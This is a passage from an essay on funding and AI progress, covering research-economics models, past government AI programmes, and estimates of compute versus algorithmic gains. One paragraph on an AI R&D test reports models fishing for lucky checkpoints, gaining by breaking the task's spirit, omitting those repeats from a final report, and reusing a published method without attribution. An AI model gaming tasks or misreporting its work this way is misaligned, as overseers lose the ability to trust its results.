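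The calculation assumes that nothing learned in one project helps another. Waiting becomes more valuable if early results show what to try next, while running projects together becomes more valuable if teams can share discoveries as they work. Scherer also found that the more a success is worth each year, the more projects are worth running at once. Success was clearly worth a great deal during the pandemic, when each month without a vaccine meant many more deaths.

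In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) looked for the same trade-off in 29 real product innovations. They studied why some projects are more expensive to hurry than others, and compared how long the projects took with the time that would have earned the most profit. They measured the cost of speed as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when time is cut by 1%. At an elasticity of 1.5, for example, halving the time would make a project 2.8 times as expensive. The profit comparison relied on managers' estimates, and managers can only guess what their project would have cost at a speed they didn't choose.

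Some people who ran such projects denied there was any trade-off between speed and cost. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Scherer and Peck agreed that this is true of very slow projects, which keep paying for offices and idle staff. A project that is already moving fast has little of that waste to cut, and some of its steps can't start until others finish, whatever the budget.

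### Problems of unknown difficulty

These models need a list of approaches and a chance of success for each. When the idea is missing, a funder may not know how much work finding it will take, even to within a factor of a thousand. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple way to estimate the returns in that case.

Suppose that a problem stays completely unsolved until total spending reaches some amount D, its difficulty, and is then solved. The funder believes that D lies somewhere between x and y but has no idea of its size within that range. It is then reasonable to think D as likely to be between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. In mathematical terms, the logarithm of D is spread evenly between ln x and ln y. The chance of having solved the problem after spending z is the share of that range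 already covered:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling total spending, z, always adds ln 2 to the numerator, so each doubling raises the chance of success by the same amount. If x is $1 million and y is $10 billion, that amount is 7.5 percentage points. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion raises the chance no more than going from $1 million to $2 million, but costs a thousand times as much.

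Once a field has spent $1 billion without success, D must be above $1 billion, and the chance that the second billion will solve the problem rises from 7.5% to 30%. That increase favors continuing, but it assumes the funder is certain that $10 billion would be enough. If the funder had thought at the start that there was a 50% chance that no realistic amount would be enough, then after the first billion fails there is only a 20% chance that the problem can be solved for $10 billion or less, and a 6% chance that the second billion will solve it.

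The rule fails when the funder knows more about the problem. A project that needs $100 million of routine work before anyone can test the new idea has no chance of success below that sum. If a slow method is sure to work for $10 billion, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that amount. Cotton-Barratt mentions both exceptions. Discoveries in other fields can also make a problem cheaper to solve over time. A biologist looking for cancer genes today can read DNA at a tiny fraction of what it cost in the 1970s, so a funder who waits may get more for the same money.

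Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to a whole field with many separate problems. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally useful. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve the first ten for $10 million, the next ten for another $100 million and the last ten for another $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds roughly the same benefit. This holds only if the problems vary widely in difficulty, their benefits are unrelated to their difficulty, and no single discovery matters far more than the others.

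The general search for better training methods in AI fits this second case fairly well, because many modest improvements have added up. Much ordinary grant-funded research is similar. A funder who thinks that AI can't get much further without one particular insight should use the formula for a single problem and expect no results for a long time.

### What AI still lacks

Leading researchers disagree about whether AI needs such an insight. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that AI models generalise much worse than people, who can learn a skill from far fewer examples. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that models trained on text lack a proper understanding of the physical world. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has named continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training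 ends, as something models lack. Investors have directly funded some of the research into these problems. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product.

Continual learning has since become a less convincing example of a missing idea. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to get substantially better at a board game over ten attempts. The problem isn't solved, because ten games is much less practice than a person gets over months of learning a job. But AI has improved at many things that once seemed to need a breakthrough, so funders should be cautious about any list of missing ideas.

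AI may also help find the ideas. Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. They chose a recent method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The paper describing it was too new for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to have been trained on it. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

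Neither model came close to the human method. Sol's best attempt achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Only 15% remained after adjusting for the slowdown and for gains that came from breaking the spirit of the task, and that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's final report didn't mention the repeats.

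The human paper was probably in newer models' training data, but they still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and stopped after several experiments gave poor results. These models already had the idea, so part of the difficulty was making it work.

The test covers only one invention, which Epoch AI could choose only because its inventors had succeeded. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed too, and the test had no human comparison group. Even so, the result should worry anyone who expects to buy ideas by running more copies of such models, because people would have to check every claimed success.

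### Proofs and experiments

In mathematics, AI did far better that autumn. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Claude found the proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach at first but Claude was far ahead near the end, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November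 2026). On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

These results show that money can indirectly help produce a missing idea. Since 2000, a private institute had offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had collected it. AI companies spent many billions on models and chips, mostly for other purposes, and ended up with a tool that could help find one.

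Research on training methods is different mainly because ideas are expensive to test. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 ideas and only one is good. Testing them all costs $10,000 if a computer can check each for a dollar, but $50 million if each needs a $5,000 training run. Training runs are also less reliable than proof checkers because their results vary by chance. If 5% of the useless ideas look good on the first try, researchers have about 500 false successes to rule out. Proof checkers avoid this problem, so a model that is usually wrong, or that exaggerates, can still be very useful to a mathematician.

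Answers that are easy to check also make it easier to train the model by reinforcement learning. A mathematician also starts with a precise statement to prove or disprove, whereas an AI researcher can't know in advance whether a better training method exists or which measurement would reveal it. When the company Prime Intellect set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents started with the information that a better method existed, a valuable hint that researchers rarely get.

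A new proof can also count as a success without being useful. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) gives a faster way to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The new method lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992. This overturned a standard assumption, which many computer scientists had made, that the time must grow with the square of the list's length. For a list of a million numbers, though, the lower exponent by itself saves only about 1% of the work, and a gain that small would barely affect an AI company's training costs.

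Progress doesn't always speed up where it is easy to measure. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had sped up, but that progress on seven measures of algorithmic efficiency had not clearly done so. These included the strength of a chess program, the compression of text and the time needed to train small models, all of which a computer can score. People had been improving them for years, so the easy gains were probably gone. The public records also leave out anything laboratories keep secret, and METR's later study of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving faster than before.

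AI's contributions seem to be getting deeper on the cheapest tasks. In one contest, entrants try to train an image-recognition program as quickly as possible. Each entry costs so little to run that the testers could run it 200 times to average out luck. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made shallow changes, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced real innovations. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists deep ideas that came from people in a similar contest for small language models. One of these, Muon, is an improved way of adjusting a model's parameters that cut training time by 21% in October 2024.

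Funders can help AI researchers find ideas by making ideas cheaper to test. For training methods, this means finding small experiments that reliably predict results in large models. The optimizer Muon began in a contest to train a tiny model, and companies later used versions of it to train very large ones. Finding out that it still worked at that scale required paying for large training runs.

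## What did earlier surges of AI funding achieve?

Governments paid for much of AI research before companies took over in the 2010s. Several times they spent heavily for a few years, were disappointed and cut funding, which led to lean periods known as "AI winters". The programmes usually lacked something that money could not buy at the time, though some trained people and built tools that contributed to later research.

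### Translating Russian

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It used a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and three of them later asked a committee of scientists, ALPAC, for advice. According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the agencies spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work over about ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American research on translation itself got only $12 million to $13 million, because much of the rest probably went on computer equipment.

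The committee found no useful machine translation. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations, and read 21% more slowly. After eight years, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. Human translators weren't scarce. About 500 had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington.

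Early researchers had computers with little memory and slow storage, but Hutchins (1995), in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, considers the lack of help from linguists a bigger handicap. American linguists had almost ignored meaning. One program printed "onion/bow" because the same Russian word means both, and another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Choosing the right translation takes some knowledge of what the text is about. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the committee that researchers lacked the basic knowledge they needed and that nobody could say when they would have it.

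ALPAC wanted some research to continue, and proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on studying language with computers, more than the agencies had spent on translation in an average year. It wanted large projects because small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive". But the public mostly remembered the verdict on translation. Nelson (1967), in a news report for *Science*, counted only a small number of American institutions still working on translation, though Hutchins points out that several projects had ended before the committee reported.

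The cuts probably delayed useful but limited systems. Canada kept paying for research, and from 1977 a program developed in Montreal translated weather forecasts, which use few words and many fixed phrases. General translation would have had to wait anyway. Around 1990, IBM researchers found a more promising approach, in which a computer learned from millions of sentences the Canadian parliament had published in both English and French. No computer of 1966 could have learned from that much text in a reasonable time.

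Some of the early work lasted. Programs that analysed grammar showed linguists that everyday sentences are far more ambiguous than they had believed. Peter Toma, who left the Georgetown project in 1962, later developed Systran, a translation program that the European Commission used for decades.

### British AI and the Lighthill report

A large grant from Britain's Science Research Council helped set up an AI department at Edinburgh University in the 1960s, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). By the early 1970s the council was worried about the results and asked an outsider, the mathematician James Lighthill, to survey the field. The survey wasn't entirely independent. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill at the start, and that he had always believed the best research stays close to practical problems.

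The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and replies from researchers. Lighthill approved of work on practical automation and on the brain, but not of the work in between, on general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs. He saw the combinatorial explosion as the main obstacle. A program with ten choices at every step has to consider 100,000 possibilities to look five steps ahead, and 10 billion to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further, so spending more on machines would have helped very little.

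The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that researchers had known this for years and were looking for rules of thumb that let a program skip most of the possibilities. Nobody could yet know, he said, how well these would work. Both men were partly right. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by combining such rules with special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. But as Lighthill expected, nobody built a general system that could learn from a large store of knowledge before the end of the century.

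British researchers also lacked things that money could buy. Donald Michie, founder of the Edinburgh group, wrote that the United States supported at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. He wanted an American computer, the DEC System 10, mainly because the big American laboratories wrote their software for it. Sutherland thought much of the British work was about seven years behind. A new computer would have helped Edinburgh catch up with the Americans, but they hadn't solved the combinatorial explosion either.

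Instead, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who had started a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, had trouble finding funding in Britain and left for the United States. Lighthill, however, claimed in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes that the upheaval had greatly helped AI research at Edinburgh.

### Three programmes of the 1980s

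Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason with knowledge. It spent ¥54 billion (about $417 million) over ten years and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The engineers used logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They built both the software and computers that ran it on many processors at once. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised the enormous gains from using the processors together.

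The project still had less influence than its supporters had hoped. Shapiro (1992), who had believed in the approach, wrote that the engineers had shown it to be practical but not better than the alternatives. One reason was that they developed the applications in an artificial setting, without the people who would need them. Somebody also had to write down everything the computer should know. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics were wrong to expect commercial products because the aim was basic research. The project did train hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science (The New York Times, *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation*, 1992).

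Fear of Japan helped DARPA, the American defence research agency, get money from Congress for its Strategic Computing Initiative. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report that the agency spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. DARPA planned to improve chips, computers and AI programs together, then combine them in a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

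DARPA expected the AI to come from expert systems, which apply rules collected from human experts. According to Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, it wanted to go from 2,000 rules, applied at 50 to 100 a second, to 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. Engineers did produce much faster computers. But the 475 rules for MYCIN, an earlier medical system, had taken 20 person-years to write, and at that pace 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200. Large sets of rules also became unmanageable, and nobody could write rules for everything a camera might see. Shadows confused the army vehicle, as did dirt that heavy trucks had tracked onto the road. Once DARPA had eased the shortage of computing power, the lack of a good AI method limited progress.

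Other parts of the programme worked well. DARPA supported MOSIS, a service that made chips for researchers and students. They emailed a design and got a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars, because MOSIS put many designs into one batch. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989 and contributed to the Geometry Engine, an early graphics chip. Strategic Computing also funded some of the first useful speech recognition and a planning program called DART. DART reportedly saved the military more during the 1991 Gulf War than the whole initiative had cost, although that estimate seems to come from DARPA's own director.

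DARPA kept most of its networking research out of the initiative. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wonders what would have happened if the initiative had supported networking instead of AI, since Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web at the time with almost no money. Only that last step was cheap, though, because the web ran on the internet, and DARPA had paid for much of the early work on the internet.

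Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, which began in 1983. The government contributed about £200 million and companies about £150 million to joint research on chips, software and AI. Companies and universities got used to working together, but the programme did little to increase British computer makers' sales. One of its AI projects produced a method for finding corners in pictures that programmers still use. Engineers at the electronics company Plessey presented the method at the Alvey Vision Conference in 1988.

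### Neural networks wait for hardware

None of these programmes relied on neural networks, which learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. By the late 1980s researchers had the main methods for training them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each number in a network to reduce its errors. In 1989 Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, to read handwritten digits. AlexNet, the image-recognition model of 2012, worked in much the same way on a far larger scale:

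| | Bell Labs, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Size of each picture | 16 × 16 pixels, grey | 224 × 224 pixels, colour |
| Parameters | about 10,000 | 60 million |
| Hardware | one workstation | two gaming graphics chips |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. The workstation at Bell Labs did one or two million operations a second, so the same training would have taken around 10,000 years. A large Connection Machine, a parallel computer that Strategic Computing had supported, cost millions of dollars and could do about three billion operations a second. It would have taken about five years, and nobody had the images needed for training.

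In Gwern's paraphrase, Hinton says neural networks failed in the 1980s because computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers got some details wrong, such as the networks' starting values. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland showed how much the computers had mattered. They trained ordinary networks with backpropagation on a graphics chip, using many distorted copies of the training pictures, and beat all earlier results on a standard test of handwritten digits.

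Few researchers kept working on neural networks in the 1990s and early 2000s, and Canada supported several who did. Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he didn't want to depend on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research helped pay for his post, which left him more time for research. In 2004 the institute agreed to fund a small programme in which Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and others met regularly. The programme cost well under $1 million a year.

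In 2006 Hinton's group published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. The method attracted new people to the subject, but AlexNet didn't use it. The Canadian money probably helped more by keeping experienced researchers and their students at work until the hardware was good enough than by producing this method.

Meanwhile, computer gamers had paid for the hardware. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require, and in 2007 Nvidia released software that made the chips much easier to program for other purposes. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used graphics chips to train a neural network called AlexNet on pictures from ImageNet, a dataset published in 2009. They also used some newer ideas, including a simpler rule for how strongly an artificial neuron responds, which made training several times faster. In the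 2012 ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at what a picture showed. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

### Ideas that suit the hardware

Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software people already have, even if other ideas are just as good. In the 1980s, most processors did one calculation at a time, and the popular AI languages, such as Lisp, were designed for handling symbols and rules. Both favoured expert systems. Neural networks needed parallel chips, and began to succeed when researchers could use the ones made for games. Hooker fears that unfashionable ideas are now even less likely to succeed, because companies design their chips for neural networks. Developing a chip for something else typically takes two to three years and costs $30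 million to $80 million.

The Connection Machine is evidence against a strong version of this argument. It had the parallel design that neural networks need, and researchers ran them on it, but it was far too slow for anything like AlexNet. Neural networks therefore needed faster chips as well as a different type of chip. The claim that better ideas are losing today is also hard to test, since nobody can point to one and show that it would win with the right hardware. Still, Hooker's worry is a good reason to make unusual chips cheap to try, and MOSIS had already shown one way to do that.

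### Was it too early?

Gwern concludes that it was too early for the AI that DARPA wanted. That seems right. In 1985 no government could have bought the photographs in ImageNet or the chips of 2012, which took decades of spending by the whole computer industry to develop. If DARPA had spent the entire $1 billion on neural networks, it would probably have got better digit and speech recognition, but nothing like today's AI.

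This is easy to say in hindsight. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment published in the leading computing journal *Communications of the ACM* while the programme was running, called the programme ambitious and perhaps overscheduled "but basically sound". But at an AI conference in 1984, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned that inflated expectations would end in another collapse. A funder who asked around would have heard both opinions. "The time wasn't ripe" is also a suspect explanation, because people can say it about anything that failed. Yngve and Lighthill deserve more credit because they named a specific obstacle in advance.

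Defenders of the early programmes point to the work that came out of them. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a van on a real road, partly with Strategic Computing money. Gwern traces Waymo's driverless taxis back to the robot races that DARPA held in the 2000s, and those races back to Strategic Computing's clumsy vehicles.

Tracing successes back to earlier grants tends to give the funding too much credit, because a historian can find such a link for almost any success but can't see what the same people would have done without the money. The engineers of the Fifth Generation project became experts in logic programming, which later AI hardly used. The case that funding helped later AI is much more convincing for MOSIS and for the work on parallel computing, which would have been useful whichever AI method had succeeded.

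It is also hard to say how long the cuts delayed progress. For neural networks, a rough upper limit is five years, the time between graphics chips becoming easy to program in 2007 and AlexNet in 2012. More researchers and earlier funding for ImageNet might have produced the same result sooner, but hardly before 2007 with the same hardware. The cuts may have done more damage to smaller goals, such as translating routine documents, and to Britain, which had trained Hinton and then lost him.

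Canada's small, steady funding looks like much better value than the surges, but people tell this story because it ended well. Most of the other groups that spent decades on unfashionable ideas with small grants are forgotten.

### Private money now

Companies now spend far more than those governments did. In today's prices, the Fifth Generation project, Strategic Computing and Alvey together cost very roughly $5 billion over a decade. OpenAI spends that much on computing power in about five weeks, at the rate its president gave for 2026.

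DARPA paid for fast computers in the hope that someone would find an AI method that could use them. Today's laboratories already have methods that improve with more compute and data, so they can spend most of their money on chips and expect some return. They also have paying customers, whereas the agencies that funded machine translation already had plenty of human translators. A single critical report, like the ALPAC report that nearly ended funding for machine translation, is therefore unlikely to end today's funding, though nervous lenders might reduce it.

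Private spending benefits outside researchers less than some of the public programmes did. Any student with a good design could use MOSIS, and Japan gave away the Fifth Generation software. AI companies publish some of their methods but keep their best models private, and competitors can usually learn from a company's failed experiment only by paying to repeat it.

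## How much would AI progress change if money or computing power changed?

Because nobody can rerun the past ten years of AI research with half the money, economists and forecasters have asked researchers what they think would have happened, or modeled the effects of more or less compute.

### What researchers thought in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked some of them how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents expected to lose the most progress from halving the fall in computing costs and the least from halving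 researchers' effort or algorithmic progress, with funding and datasets in between. The five estimates were fairly close together, and respondents thought all the inputs had mattered a great deal.

Individual answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%. Taken literally, an answer of 100% for funding means that AI would have made no progress in ten years on half the money. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers, datasets and compute. In addition, halving the fall in computing prices can reduce the available compute more than halving the budget would. If computing becomes 16 times cheaper in a decade, its price has halved four times. If the price halves only twice, computing becomes 4 times cheaper, so the same money buys a quarter as much compute, while half the budget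 at the original prices would buy half as much. This may partly explain why computing costs came first.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked more than 400 AI researchers about their own work. *The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser and colleagues, 2023) reports that more of them named talent than compute as a limit on their projects, and that with a bigger budget they would more often hire people than buy compute. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers' effort came near the bottom. A team that can rent all the chips it needs may find hiring its biggest problem even if most of its field's progress comes from cheap computing.

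Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents were describing a field in which people wrote nearly all the code and few projects needed today's amounts of compute. They also didn't foresee how fast the field would change. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to need about 27 years to solve famous open problems in mathematics, such as those with a million-dollar prize, but three years later Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

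### Chips or methods?

A more direct approach is to compare the performance of successive models with the compute they used. If a new model performs better than researchers would expect from its compute alone, they credit the difference to better methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. From these scores and data on training compute, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Other estimates range from threefold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold for all of training. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If it grows 4.5-fold and progress is counted in doublings, better methods account for 42% of progress at the threefold rate, 54% at the sixfold rate and 60% at the tenfold rate.

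MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, which are often catching up with models that used more. Developers can train such a model on a better model's answers, and the figure leaves out the compute behind those answers. It is therefore probably a better guide to how fast followers can reduce the compute they need than to how fast the leaders improve.

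In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that better methods had been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same point, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

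Outsiders had usually assumed that Claude models used more compute than this. If they estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for a model that used 10^26, its methods were three times as efficient as they had calculated. The yearly rate of improvement changes only if the error grew over time, because an equal error in every year cancels out.

Anthropic rents the equivalent of 300,000 H100s at Colossus. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could do 10^26 operations in about ten days. So Anthropic uses far more compute than its final training runs need, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Much of the progress attributed to better methods in the split came from experiments that needed chips, so a laboratory that lost half its compute would also develop fewer new methods.

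The recent acceleration is just as hard to divide between new methods and added computing power. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar change in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Reasoning was a new method, but developers also used more computing power for reinforcement learning and for letting models think longer. The three measures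 that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, so progress elsewhere may have changed less.

### Methods that need scale

Some methods help small models little and large models a great deal. The gain from such a method depends on both the method and the compute, so it can't be meaningfully divided into a share from each.

An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this gain by changing one part of a small language model at a time and measuring how much compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half of the compute. All the tested improvements together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying the separate gains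 would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold.

Two changes that help large models more than small ones seem to explain most of the difference. The first was the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold gain for an early version of the Transformer. The second change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which multiplies the gain by 3.7. All the other changes included multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two main changes account for 88% of the doublings in it.

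These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Gundlach and colleagues checked that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between the trends is off by a quarter. But the study does not cover reasoning models, and better data or untested methods might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate. The evidence that scale matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 88% figure.

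Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which a model's ability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its methods or its compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is 100 and the quality of the methods is 50, ability is 5,000. Doubling the quality to 100 raises ability to 10,000, but doubling the quality again adds nothing unless the laboratory gets more compute.

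Real methods are less extreme, but the effect would still matter to a laboratory with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods for very small models improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in hardware. A small laboratory can gain much less than a large one from the same papers. It may also overlook a good idea because it looks useless in a small experiment.

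Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on which design the models are compared with. Suppose a developer trains ever larger models that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap widens with size, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. Someone who extended the first trend could forecast rapid progress even if nobody invented anything.

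Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that methods would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing, but thinks the difference is small. In his made-up example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and the company's 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. If the company tests the 2026 methods with only the 10^25 operations that its 2025 model used, the gain is 2.5-fold. The two figures are close because compute grew only threefold between the two models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare models across a decade in which compute grew enormously.

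This is a good answer for a one-year freeze. Over three years, though, a yearly gain of 2.5-fold compounds to 16-fold, and a yearly gain of 3.3-fold compounds to 36-fold. The calculation also starts with methods the company has already found, perhaps through experiments it couldn't have run on a fixed stock of chips.

### Less compute

Forecasts of less compute differ partly because they reduce it in different ways:

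| What happens to compute | Forecast |
|---|---|
| It grows more slowly from about 2028 | AI that can do month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 |
| Companies limit work on better models to 15% of it from January 2027 | Very fast, AI-driven progress starts about a year later |
| Research and training compute falls tenfold and stays there | Progress takes about six times as long |

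The first forecast comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI agent completes half of the time. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. Their model says that

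growth of the time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of methods)

and that the growth of methods is in turn proportional to the growth of compute for experiments, as Jones's equation implies in the long run. If all compute grows half as fast, both terms in the brackets halve, and so does the growth of the time horizon.

The length of tasks AI can complete would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Starting from tasks that take one working day, AI would reach tasks of a working week in about 33 months instead of 16, and tasks of a working month in about five years instead of two and a half. More distant goals are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace. For the same reason, the forecast has AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time arriving seven years later than it would without the slowdown, compared with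 four years later for AI that completes them 50% of the time. The slowdown is based on OpenAI's plans for spending on compute, as The Information reported them in 2025, and such plans change quickly.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were built with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as they expected, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and AI becomes able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. The evidence is limited, since it covers only two families, both from before reasoning models became common.

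The forecast depends most on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits the search for methods. Adding a growing number of human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that do research could change the forecast much more. The model excludes the possibility that they speed up research on the chips a company already has, yet METR concluded that AI was already causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A strict link between compute and progress therefore looks less plausible than it did in 2025, though how much AI labour can replace compute remains as uncertain as the estimates of σ.

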